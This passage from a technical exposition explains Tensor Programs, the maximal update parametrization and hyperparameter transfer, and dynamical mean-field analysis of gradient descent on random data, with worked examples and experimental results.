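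After ten layers, the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance 20. A matrix that multiplied squared lengths by 21 along 1/21 of the directions and mapped the rest to zero would have the same mean and variance. Choosing the right variance for the weights keeps the average gradient stable but does not prevent this distortion. Replacing ReLU with a function whose slope is close to 1 removes the diagonal factors' contribution to the variance of the squared singular values, but the Gaussian matrices still add 1 to it per layer.

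The calculation assumes that the weights are free from the diagonal matrices. This is not obvious, because $D^l$ contains $\varphi'(W^lx^{l-1})$ and so depends on the weights. Researchers had only checked the assumption numerically until Yang proved it, in a result Yang calls the Free Independence Principle. In any tensor program with polynomially bounded functions, the Gaussian matrices are free from every diagonal matrix whose entries are a bounded function of the program's vectors. This justifies the earlier calculation for fully connected networks when $\varphi'$ is bounded, as it is for ReLU and $\tanh$, and the result extends to other architectures.

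The proof analyzes the products $(J^\top J)^kz$ with a standard Gaussian vector $z$, as in the proof of the semicircle law. The vector $z$ has the same role as the output weights in the gradient independence result. It has mean 0 and is independent of the network, and every vector in the computation of $(J^\top J)^kz$ changes sign when $z$ does. All correlations with the forward pass therefore vanish, and one can replace the diagonal matrices by independent copies.

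In 2018 Xiao and colleagues used signal propagation and dynamical isometry to choose the initial weights of a convolutional network with 10,000 layers. They trained it without batch normalisation or skip connections (links that carry a vector past several layers). The theorems apply when the depth stays fixed as the width grows, so they do not by themselves guarantee success for a network that is deeper than it is wide.

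## Networks in training: feature learning and scaling with width

With the usual random output weights, the gradient independence assumption holds at initialisation, but training breaks it. The first gradient step adds terms to the early layers' weights that contain the transpose of a later layer's initial weight matrix, and the next forward pass multiplies the result by that initial matrix. Whether the resulting correction term matters depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width.

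### The first gradient step

Take a network with two hidden layers whose input is a single number $\xi$:

$$h^1=\xi u,\qquad x^1=\varphi(h^1),\qquad h^2=Wx^1,\qquad x^2=\varphi(h^2),\qquad f=\frac1n\,v\cdot x^2 .$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$. The backward pass, with all gradients multiplied by $n$ to keep their coordinates of order 1, is

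$$dh^2=v\odot\varphi'(h^2),\qquad dx^1=W^\top dh^2,\qquad dh^1=dx^1\odot\varphi'(h^1).$$

Let $\chi$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Under the maximal update parametrization (μP), which gives each layer its own learning rate, one step of gradient descent replaces the weights by

$$u-\eta\chi\xi\,dh^1,\qquad W-\frac{\eta\chi}n\,dh^2\,(x^1)^\top,\qquad v-\eta\chi\,x^2 ,$$

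where $\eta$ does not depend on the width. Now run the updated network on an input $\bar\xi$, with a bar on every new quantity:

$$\bar h^1=\bar\xi u-\eta\chi\xi\bar\xi\;\varphi'(h^1)\odot W^\top dh^2,\qquad
\bar h^2=W\bar x^1-\eta\chi\,\frac{x^1\cdot\bar x^1}n\,dh^2 .$$

The vector $\bar x^1=\varphi(\bar h^1)$ contains $W^\top dh^2$, and $W$ multiplies it. The correction rule of the tensor program section therefore gives an extra multiple of $dh^2$:

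$$\bar h^2\approx G-\eta\chi\Big(\xi\bar\xi\;\mathbb E\big[\varphi'(Z^{h^1})\varphi'(Z^{\bar h^1})\big]+\mathbb E\big[Z^{x^1}Z^{\bar x^1}\big]\Big)\,dh^2 .$$

Here $G$ is a Gaussian vector correlated with $h^2$. The first expectation is the correction term, and the second comes from the change in $W$. Both move $h^2$ along $dh^2$, the direction in which the output responds. The difference between $G$ and $h^2$ has no component in that direction, because it does not involve $v$. Training the first layer therefore changes the output to first order only through the correction term.

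To isolate the effect of reusing $W$ in the backward pass, Yang and Hu (2020) first analyse a modified training procedure that replaces $W^\top$ there with an independent copy. Every matrix product in this procedure stays Gaussian. With the true transpose, $\bar h^2$ is in general no longer Gaussian, because $dh^2$ is a product of $v$ and a function of $h^2$. The analysis appears in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, the fourth Tensor Programs paper.

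A linear example shows the size of the error. Let $\varphi$ be the identity, $\xi=\bar\xi=1$, and let the loss be $\frac12(f-1)^2$. The initial output tends to 0, so $\chi=-1$. Then $dh^2=v$, both expectations equal 1, and

$$\bar h^2\approx h^2+\eta g+2\eta v,\qquad \bar f=\frac1n(v+\eta h^2)\cdot\bar h^2\;\to\;3\eta ,$$

where $g$ is fresh Gaussian noise. With an independent copy in the backward pass, the term $2\eta v$ shrinks to $\eta v$ and the output is $2\eta$. At $\eta=1/3$ the real network reaches its target of 1 in a single step, while the independent copy gives 2/3.

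After this step, the output weights contain $x^2$, which depends on $W$, so the condition for ignoring the correction in the backward pass also fails, and $W^\top d\bar h^2$ needs its own correction. At step $t$ the correction has one term for each earlier step. Yang and Hu write the whole training run as a tensor program and apply the Master Theorem, which gives the limit of the network's output after any fixed number of steps.

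### What changes in the neural tangent scaling

The neural tangent scaling divides the output by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. It also writes $W=w/\sqrt n$ and trains $w$, all with one learning rate $\eta$. If we repeat the calculation, each of the three updates is smaller than in μP by a factor $\sqrt n$. For the linear example and an error of 1 in the output, this gives:

| Effect of one step | Neural tangent scaling | μP |
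|---|---|---|
| Shift of $h^2$ along $v$, from the change in $W$ | $\eta/\sqrt n$ | $\eta$ |
| Shift of $h^2$ along $v$, from the correction term | $\eta/\sqrt n$ | $\eta$ |
| Change in the output | $3\eta$ | $3\eta$ |

In the neural tangent scaling, the correction changes a typical activation by about 0.003 at width 10,000 and $\eta=1/3$. This and all other changes in the activations vanish as the width $n$ grows, so the network's features stay as they were at initialisation.

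The output still changes by $3\eta$ because it sums $n$ tiny shifts that all push it in the same direction. The correction therefore remains in the output as the first layer's contribution to the neural tangent kernel. But each later step starts from almost the same activations, so in the limit the kernel stays fixed and one step has no effect on the next.

In a network with one hidden linear layer, the neural tangent and μP scalings give different outputs after two training steps. With $\eta=0.2$ and an initial output of 0, the first step brings the output to 0.4 in both. In the neural tangent limit the kernel stays at 2, so the second step adds $0.2\times2\times0.6$, where 0.6 is the remaining error, and the output becomes 0.64. In μP the first step moves the weights of the two layers towards each other and raises the kernel to 2.08, and the output after the second step is 0.655.

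### A family of scalings and a dichotomy

Yang and Hu place these choices in one family. In a network with $L$ hidden layers, each weight matrix is $W^l=n^{-a_l}w^l$, with $l=L+1$ for the output weights, and training updates $w^l$. The entries of $w^l$ start with variance $n^{-2b_l}$, and the learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$.

| Scaling | $a_l$: first, middle, output | $b_l$: first, middle, output | $c$ | $r$ |
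|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Neural tangent | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ |
| μP | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 |

Different exponents can describe the same network, because adding $\theta$ to every $a_l$, subtracting $\theta$ from every $b_l$ and subtracting $2\theta$ from $c$ changes nothing. The exponents affect training only through the initial size of the entries of $W^l$, which is $n^{-(a_l+b_l)}$, and the effective learning rate of $W^l$, which is $n^{-(c+2a_l)}$. In the standard and neural tangent scalings, this learning rate is $1/n$ for the middle and output matrices. In μP it is $n$ for the first matrix, 1 for the middle ones and $1/n$ for the output matrix.

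The standard scaling is the default in common software, usually with a learning rate that does not depend on width ($c=0$). This is unstable in the limit because the output after one step grows in proportion to $n$, so the learning rate has to fall like $1/n$ ($c=1$ in the table).

The last column holds the exponent that decides the behaviour. Activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount of order $n^{-r}$ during training, with

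$$r=\min\big(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1},\;2a_{L+1}+c\big)+c-1+\min_{l\le L}\big(2a_l+[l=1]\big).$$

The bracket $[l=1]$ is 1 for the first layer and 0 otherwise. The first minimum gives the size of the backward vectors, which the output weights determine, either at initialisation or after training has changed them. The effective learning rate contributes $c+2a_l$. The $-1$ comes from multiplying the update by an activation vector, which adds up $n$ terms of the same sign. The first layer has no such sum because the input has a fixed dimension.

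Yang and Hu consider scalings that are stable, so that activations and outputs do not blow up, and nontrivial, so that the output changes during training. They prove that each of these has exactly one of two limits. If $r=0$, the activations of the last hidden layer change by order 1, which they call feature learning. If $r>0$, training follows a kernel rule, in which a step on the input $\xi_t$ shifts the output at any input $\xi$ by $-\eta\chi_t K(\xi,\xi_t)$, with a kernel $K$ that never changes. The proof assumes that $\varphi$ is $\tanh$ or a smooth approximation of ReLU. A linear network in which only the first layer trains has both properties, so the dichotomy does not follow from the definitions alone. The dichotomy also means that no scaling in the family has an intermediate limit, such as one in which the output follows a second-order version of the kernel rule.

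Both the standard and the neural tangent scalings fall on the kernel side. Real networks in the standard scaling do learn features, which does not contradict the theorem because it concerns only the limit of infinite width. In the kernel limit, pretraining does not help with a later task because it leaves the features unchanged. On the feature-learning side, many scalings have $r=0$, but in all except μP at least one weight matrix changes too little to matter in the limit. Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable scaling that updates every matrix as much as stability allows.

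They tested the limits on Word2Vec, which learns vectors for words from text, and on learning to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the infinite μP network behaves exactly like a finite one whose width is the number of inputs plus outputs, so they could compute it. On both tasks, the infinite μP network beat the kernel limit and the finite networks, whose performance approached its own as they grew wider. The word vectors for American cities and states separated into two groups with feature learning, but were essentially random in the kernel limit.

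### Tuning a small model for a large one

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that one chooses before training, usually by trial. For the largest models, even a few trials cost too much. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed choosing hyperparameters on a small model. If training approaches a limit as width grows, the best learning rate should also settle, and one can copy it from a narrow model to a wide one.

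In an image classifier with standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. With μP it stayed put. Language models use the optimiser Adam, which divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate. The paper therefore had to derive new exponents:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
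|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embedding) and biases | 1 | $n$ | 1 |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | 1 | $1/n$ |
| Output | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

The Adam column follows from counting the terms each layer sums. A hidden neuron sums the effects of $n$ weight changes, which mostly have the same sign, so each change must be of order $1/n$. An embedding layer looks up a word's vector without summing, so its learning rate can stay constant. Attention layers compare words through the inner product of two vectors of length $d$. Training makes these vectors correlated, so μP divides the product by $d$ instead of the standard $\sqrt d$.

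The language experiments compared copied settings with published ones.

| Target model | Small model | Trials on small model | Measure | Copied settings | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | 64 | BLEU, higher is better | 35.33 | 35.40 |
| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | 64 | BLEU | 26.34 | 26.40 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | 256 | Test loss | 1.683 | 1.731 |
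| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 467 | Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 |

The translation scores are medians over repeated searches, and on these tasks copying matched the well-tuned defaults but did not beat them. The same computation allowed only five direct trials of the 40-million-parameter model, which gave a median of 35.00. It allowed three for the larger translation model, and the median search ended in a diverged run. Copying settings with standard scaling made training diverge in both translation tasks and for BERT. The whole search for BERT used about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

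In the best-known experiment, on GPT-3, the target had 32 blocks and width 4,096, and the small model had the same depth and width 256. The team sampled six hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate and the initial scale of the weights, in 467 runs, of which 101 diverged. They trained 350 of the runs on 4 billion tokens of text each and the other 117 on 16 billion each, while the target trained on 300 billion. Together the runs processed about eleven times as many tokens as the target, but on a model 168 times smaller, so the search took about 7% as much compute as training the target.

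The resulting model performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short texts, it scored 72.0% without examples, against 67.4% for the published 6.7-billion-parameter model. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it did better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model without examples (73.5% against 70.3%) but worse with several (74.7% against 79.1%).

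The paper reports flaws in this comparison. The team retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different position encoding from the target's. The target also used a different learning-rate schedule, and 32-bit arithmetic after 16-bit runs diverged. Some of the gain may have come from these differences. The evidence that copying works is stronger than the evidence for how much it improves a model of this size.

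In *Tensor Programs V*, settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, did not transfer well. Transfer between depths worked only for some transformer designs, and the best initial scale did not carry over. Copying settings from a small model is useful only if the best learning rate converges at a width where the network itself is still far from its limit, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. The learning rate does converge this early in practice, but the theory does not explain why.

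### What later experiments found

Independent work has confirmed the transfer but disputed why it works. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Lingle's replication, *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), confirmed the method in extensive experiments but found it sensitive to architectural details.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested the components of μP in transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step (weight decay). In this setting, μP differs from the standard scaling in four ways. It uses a larger learning rate for the embedding layer, a larger one for the normalisation layers, smaller initial output weights, and division by $d$ in attention. They trained networks with all 16 combinations of these changes.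 Raising only the embedding learning rate made the standard scaling transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the instabilities of the standard scaling.

Their standard scaling already reduces the global learning rate like $1/n$, so the result does not show that the hidden-layer rule is unnecessary. It fits the counting argument above, because a global learning rate small enough for the hidden layers is too small for the embedding layer. *Tensor Programs V* had warned that wide standard networks would barely learn their word vectors.

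Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, raise a more serious objection to the $1/n$ rule, which assumes that weight changes line up with the activations they multiply, while the initial weights do not. Under this assumption, a change in the weights of a layer with $n$ inputs is $\sqrt n$ times more effective, relative to its size, than the existing weights. They measured this ratio while training LLaMA-style language models. It initially depended on width, as μP assumes, but quickly fell to about 1 at every width. They attribute this to batches that are large relative to the width, whereas the theory takes the width to infinity first.

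If the ratio is 1, relative weight changes should be the same at every width, and μP makes them too small in wide networks. Weight decay can correct this. After enough training, the relative size of each update settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Raising $\lambda$ by the same factor by which μP lowers $\eta$ therefore keeps this value the same at every width. Kosson and colleagues found good transfer with this adjustment and poor transfer without it. They conclude that μP's rule mostly acts as a gentle start to training, and that a longer learning-rate warm-up can largely replace it.

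This weakens the theoretical explanation more than the method. Both groups study runs of many steps, whereas the limit theorems fix the number of steps and let $n$ grow. Other studies also find that transfer depends on training length. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings need adjusting for runs on more tokens. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer works mainly early in training unless one adjusts weight decay.

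### Depth, other optimisers and released models

μP handles width at a fixed depth. A transformer adds the output of each block to a running vector, and with $L$ blocks one can multiply each output by $L^{-\alpha}$. In a later paper of the Tensor Programs series, Yang and colleagues had argued that $\alpha=1/2$ works best and that no $\alpha$ allows transfer across depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested this from 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial scale stay fixed for $\alpha=1$, but not for $\alpha=1/2$ or for plain μP. They call the scaling with $\alpha=1$ CompleteP.

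Their explanation resembles the dichotomy for width. Consider a block that multiplies its input $h$ by two weights and adds the result, so that $h$ becomes $h+L^{-\alpha}w_2w_1h$. For the whole network to change by order 1, each weight must move by about $L^{\alpha-1}$. The part of the block's change that is linear in these moves has size $L^{-1}$, and the part from both weights moving together has size $L^{\alpha-2}$. The second part is $L^{\alpha-1}$ times the first. For $\alpha=1/2$ this ratio is 0.1 at $L=100$ blocks and shrinks as depth grows, so each block behaves more and more like its linear approximation. For $\alpha=1$ the ratio does not depend on depth.

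In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation at the best shape, which had 32 layers, and with 34.4% less at 179 layers. Dey and colleagues trained no larger models, and their theory assumes a fixed number of training tokens, although the experimental results also held when the data grew with the model. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports a similar result for a different optimiser, where scaling in the style of CompleteP transferred learning rates across depth but a rule in the style of $\alpha=1/2$ did not.

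For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proved a version of the dichotomy in which a nonlinear "operator" replaces the kernel. The newer optimiser Muon replaces each update with an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any vector. An orthogonal change to a square matrix therefore moves activations by the same amount at every width, so the learning rate needs no further scaling, as *Extending μP* (2026) derives. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found in experiments that only a learning rate proportional to the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs transferred. A rule from a large industrial model, intended to let Adam's learning rate be reused, did not transfer. That model's depth, batch size and training length also increased with its width, which may explain why its developers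 saw good results. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) calls the question unsettled.

Researchers have also extended μP beyond standard transformers. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) scales the number of frequencies in networks that operate on functions. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) covers models that combine attention with state-space layers. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) uses μP for networks that replace compute-intensive calculations in particle physics. It takes learning rates from a small network but tunes regularisation separately, because regularisation settings do not transfer.

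Several released language models use variants of μP. Kosson and colleagues list models with published recipes, including some from the Falcon team and from Cohere in 2025. The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Kosson and colleagues note that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, that Grok-2's configuration files suggest μP, and that the GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI.

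### Counting sizes without the Master Theorem

The exponents in the Adam table came from counting how many terms of equal sign a sum contains, and the practical rules can be derived with little more than that. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), which Yang co-wrote, turns the counting into one condition on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The weights and their updates should both keep a spectral norm of order $\sqrt{n_l/n_{l-1}}$, where the layer has $n_{l-1}$ inputs and $n_l$ outputs.

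A random $n\times n$ matrix with entries of variance $1/n$ has spectral norm about 2. The update $\frac1n\,dh^2(x^1)^\top$ has spectral norm $\|dh^2\|\,\|x^1\|/n$, which is also of order 1, although its entries are smaller than the random matrix's by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) define feature learning by the spectral condition and derive CompleteP's rules for depth and weight decay from it, without the argument about linearised blocks. They then adapt the norm to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights. They think μP can be hard to derive for new architectures, and that a condition on each matrix makes the derivation easier.

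Someone who only wants to copy a learning rate therefore rarely needs the Master Theorem, because counting gives the exponents, which are enough. But counting does not distinguish the true network in the linear example from the one with an independent backward matrix, because their outputs, $3\eta$ and $2\eta$, are both of order 1. The theorem gives the constants, and so the actual limit of a training run.

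The Master Theorem also fills a gap in the counting. When $\bar x^1$ depends on $W$, a bounded spectral norm limits the length of $W\bar x^1$, but a few coordinates could in principle hold most of that length. *Tensor Programs V* shows that the coordinates stay evenly spread in the example $AA^\top\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and relies on the Master Theorem for the general case. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* also uses Tensor Programs to prove that μP is the only stable scaling that satisfies the paper's spectral condition.

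The Master Theorem gives the limit of the training loss at each fixed learning rate. This alone does not prove that learning rates transfer, because the best learning rate could still drift as the width grows if the loss curve is flat or converges unevenly. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer for linear networks of any depth. It shows that, after a fixed number of gradient steps, the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as the width grows in μP, but not in the standard and neural tangent scalings.

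## Training on random data: gradient descent analysed with message passing

In the Tensor Programs limits, the number of training examples stays fixed while the network grows. A second way to apply spin glass ideas to learning treats the data as the source of randomness. The training examples form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, where $n$ is now the number of examples instead of neurons and $d$ is the number of inputs per example. As Montanari points out, the training loss is then a random function of the weights, much as the energy of a spin glass is a random function of the spins.

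| | Tensor Programs | Training on random data |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrix | Initial weights between hidden layers | Training examples |
| Grows without limit | Number of neurons | Examples and inputs per example, in fixed proportion |
| Stays fixed | Examples, training steps | Hidden neurons, training steps |
| Source of the transpose | Backward pass | Gradient of the loss |
| One random variable represents | A neuron | A weight, or the prediction on one example |

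The behaviour of gradient descent depends strongly on $\delta=n/d$, the ratio of examples to parameters. If there are far more examples than parameters, the training loss is close to the loss on new examples, so gradient descent follows nearly the same path on both. If there are far fewer, gradient descent usually fits the data quickly. Between these extremes, the network learns some patterns that hold on new examples and also memorises part of its data.

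### Adding and subtracting Onsager terms

A gradient step multiplies the weights by $X$ to get predictions, applies the derivative of the loss to each prediction, and multiplies the result by $X^\top$. *The estimation error of general first order methods* (Celentano, Montanari and Wu, 2020) defines a class of algorithms that includes gradient descent, accelerated gradient descent and iterative soft thresholding. An algorithm in this class may multiply by $X$ or $X^\top$ and may apply any Lipschitz function to each coordinate of the vectors computed so far.

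They show that every such method can be rewritten as an AMP algorithm with memory by changing variables. The rewritten algorithm subtracts the Onsager terms after each matrix product, and the next function adds them back before performing its original computation. The rewritten algorithm computes the same numbers as the original method, but state evolution now applies to it.

### Two steps of linear regression

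Let the entries of $X$ be independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, and let the labels be $y=X\theta^*+w$. The true weights $\theta^*$ have average square 1 and the noise $w$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient descent starts from $\theta^0=0$ with

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\frac\eta\delta\,X^\top r^t,\qquad r^t=X\theta^t-y .$$

The error in the weights is $e^t=\theta^t-\theta^*$, so $r^t=Xe^t-w$. The training error is the average square of the entries of $r^t$. The test error, the mean squared error on a new example, is $\sigma^2$ plus the average square of the entries of $e^t$.

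For the first step we need $X^\top r^0=X^\top Xe^0-X^\top w$. Each column of $X$ has $n$ entries of variance $1/d$, so its squares add up to $\delta$, and $e^0$ returns with that coefficient:

$$X^\top r^0\approx\delta e^0+a^1,\qquad e^1\approx(1-\eta)\,e^0-\frac\eta\delta\,a^1 .$$

The vector $a^1$ is Gaussian noise whose variance is $\delta$ times the training error.

Now compute the new predictions. The vector $a^1$ came from multiplying $r^0$ by $X^\top$, so multiplying it by $X$ brings $r^0$ back. The squares in a row of $X$ add up to 1, and therefore

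$$r^1\approx b^1-w-\frac\eta\delta\,r^0 ,$$

where $b^1$ is Gaussian with variance equal to the average square of $e^1$. The part $b^1-w$ has the distribution of the errors on new examples. The last term exists only for training examples. Each of them has pulled the weights towards its own label, which reduces its own error.

The second gradient contains two returning vectors. The response of $r^1$ to $b^1$ is 1, which brings back $\delta e^1$. Its response to the first product $Xe^0$, through $r^0$, is $-\eta/\delta$, which brings back $-\eta e^0$. So

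$$e^2\approx(1-\eta)\,e^1+\frac{\eta^2}\delta\,e^0-\frac\eta\delta\,a^2 .$$

The second step depends on the starting point directly, and not only through $e^1$.

Take two examples per parameter, $\delta=2$, with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\eta=0.5$:

| Gradient steps | Training error | Test error | Lowest test error of any first-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
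| 2 | 0.695 | 1.438 | 1.429 |
| Many | 0.500 | 2.000 | 1.414 |

After many steps, gradient descent reaches the least-squares solution, which predicts new labels no better than the zero vector it started from. If the second step had used a new set of examples, the test error after two steps would have been 1.313.

The last column comes from a theorem of Celentano and colleagues for the case where $\theta^*$ has Gaussian coordinates. They prove that no first-order method with $2t-1$ matrix products can have a lower error than AMP whose functions are posterior means, the average value of the unknown given the information available to the algorithm. In the example, gradient descent matches this bound after one step and nearly matches it after two. The gap then widens because gradient descent cannot discount the noise it has fitted.

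The bound also applies to problems with a nonconvex loss, such as sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction with few nonzero coordinates along which the data vary most. If the signal is too weak for ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) to detect, every first-order method with a fixed number of steps fails too, unless it starts with enough information about the answer. In principle, far fewer examples than these methods need would be enough to find the direction.

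### Dynamical mean-field theory

With many small steps, the list of returning vectors grows long, and it is easier to let the step size go to zero. Gradient descent then becomes gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\theta^t}{dt}=-\frac1\delta\,X^\top\ell(X\theta^t),$$

where $\ell$ is the derivative of the loss on each example. Dynamical mean-field theory replaces this system of $d$ equations by equations for one typical weight and one typical prediction. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, prove that this is correct. In the simplest case, with labels independent of $X$, the equations are

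$$\frac{d\theta^t}{dt}=-\Gamma^t\theta^t-\int_0^tR_\ell(t,s)\,\theta^s\,ds+u^t,\qquad r^t=w^t-\frac1\delta\int_0^tR_\theta(t,s)\,\ell(r^s)\,ds .$$

Here $\theta^t$ and $r^t$ are single random numbers that change with time, and $w^t$ is no longer the label noise. Both $u$ and $w$ are Gaussian noise, correlated over time:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u^t,u^s)=\tfrac1\delta\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(r^t)\ell(r^s)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w^t,w^s)=\mathbb E\big[\theta^t\theta^s\big].$$

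The coefficient $\Gamma^t$ is the average of $\ell'(r^t)$. The memory kernel $R_\theta(t,s)$ is the response of the weight at time $t$ to a small push $u$ at time $s$, and the memory kernel $R_\ell(t,s)$ is the average response of $\ell(r^t)$ to a small push $w$ at time $s$.

The equations are self-consistent, because the noise covariance and the kernels are averages over the process that they determine. One can solve them numerically by guessing the averages, simulating many copies of $\theta^t$ and $r^t$, recomputing the averages and repeating. The theorem guarantees a unique solution.

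Each term has a counterpart in the regression example. The coefficient $\Gamma^t$ gives the Onsager term that brings back the current weights, which is $\delta e^1$ in the second step. The kernel $R_\ell$ collects the terms that bring back older weights. In the example, the response to the previous step was $-\eta/\delta$, so the kernel for squared loss starts at $-1/\delta$. Multiplying by the step size once more gives the contribution $\eta^2e^0/\delta$ to $e^2$. The term $-\eta r^0/\delta$ in the predictions is the first slice of the second integral. AMP would subtract these terms at every step, but gradient descent leaves them in, and the integrals are their sum.

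Both integrals come from reusing the data, so they would vanish if every example were used only once. As $\delta$ grows, these memory terms shrink like $1/\delta$ and the noise $u$ like $1/\sqrt\delta$, which leaves $d\theta^t/dt=-\Gamma^t\theta^t$, the gradient flow on the expected loss.

When the labels depend on true weights $\theta^*$, the first equation has an additional term proportional to $\theta^*$. This term is the part of the gradient that correlates the weights with $\theta^*$.

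The proof of Celentano and colleagues divides time into small steps, rewrites the resulting algorithm as AMP, applies state evolution, and then shows that the step size can go to zero. This last step was new and took the most work. The theorem assumes that $\ell$ and its derivatives are Lipschitz, and it covers a fixed time span, so the number of matrix products does not grow with $d$. This is often long enough to come near an optimum. In some problems, though, learning begins only after a time of order $\log d$, and later papers have used the equations for such problems too.

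The equations also give quantities that standard theory only bounds, such as the rate at which the weights approach the minimum of a strongly convex loss. Celentano and colleagues sketch an argument for this rate but don't fully prove it. For squared loss, their formula gives the lower edge of the eigenvalue distribution of $X^\top X/\delta$, which is $(1-1/\sqrt\delta)^2$, so with $\delta=2$ the distance to the minimum shrinks like $e^{-0.086t}$.

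### From spin dynamics to feature learning

Physicists developed the theory for magnets, and Sompolinsky and Zippelius used it in 1981 and 1982 to describe how the spins of a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model change over time under thermal noise. The neighbours of a spin take time to respond to it, so the Onsager term becomes an integral over the past. When the magnetisations stop changing, the integral reduces to the static term of the TAP equations. Ben Arous and Guionnet proved equations of this type in the 1990s for continuous spins with noise. Their methods needed the noise, but the reduction to AMP also covers noiseless dynamics such as gradient flow.

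In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied the theory to a recurrent neural network, in which neuron $i$ follows

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-x_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}\tanh(g\,x_j)$$

with independent Gaussian weights $J_{ij}$ of variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. Since $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are independent, the returning contributions cancel, as in the product $AAv$ of the background section, and the equation for a typical neuron has correlated noise but no memory kernel. For $g<1$ all activity dies out, and for $g>1$ it becomes chaotic.

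Training a network reintroduces the memory, because the backward pass uses the transposed weights. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the equations for a wide network that learns features. Here the random matrix is again the initial weight matrix $W$, whose entries we can take to have variance $1/n$, and the data are fixed.

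The derivation shows the origin of the memory in a single line. The forward pass computes products $W\phi$ and the backward pass computes $W^\top g$, where $\phi$ is a vector of activations and $g$ a backward vector. To find the joint distribution of the two products, one averages $\exp(-i\hat\chi^\top W\phi-ig^\top W\hat\xi)$ over $W$, where $\hat\chi$ and $\hat\xi$ are auxiliary vectors. The exponent is linear in $W$, so it is a Gaussian number multiplied by $-i$, and the average is $e^{-V/2}$, where

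$$V=\frac1n\Big(\|\hat\chi\|^2\|\phi\|^2+\|\hat\xi\|^2\|g\|^2+2\,(\hat\chi\cdot g)(\phi\cdot\hat\xi)\Big)$$

is its variance. The first two parts describe independent Gaussian noise in the forward and the backward pass. The third couples the passes and produces the memory kernels. It has the same origin as the correction term in Tensor Programs. The theory recovers the feature-learning limit that Yang and Hu had obtained from the Master Theorem.

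### Overfitting in a two-layer network

The random-data version also covers networks with a hidden layer, provided that the number $m$ of hidden neurons stays fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow. In informal notes, Lovig writes out the case

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^ma_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Training multiplies $X$ by the $m$ weight vectors $w_i$ and multiplies $X^\top$ by a function of the results, so it is a first-order method with $m$ columns. The memory kernels become $m\times m$ matrices, since one neuron's weights can influence another neuron through the data. The output weights $a_i$ can be treated as deterministic in the limit, because there are only $m$ of them and each changes by an average over all the examples, which converges to a fixed number.

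*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025), by Montanari and Urbani, starts from such equations and then lets the network grow. They found that a large network with many examples per input dimension first learns the features, meaning the directions on which the labels depend, and fits the noise in the labels only much later. The test error can therefore fall and then rise again, as in the regression example. This is one reason why stopping early works for large networks. It also means that a large network need not overfit during a run of ordinary length, even if it has enough parameters to memorise its data.

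### Decoupled Descent: removing the memory

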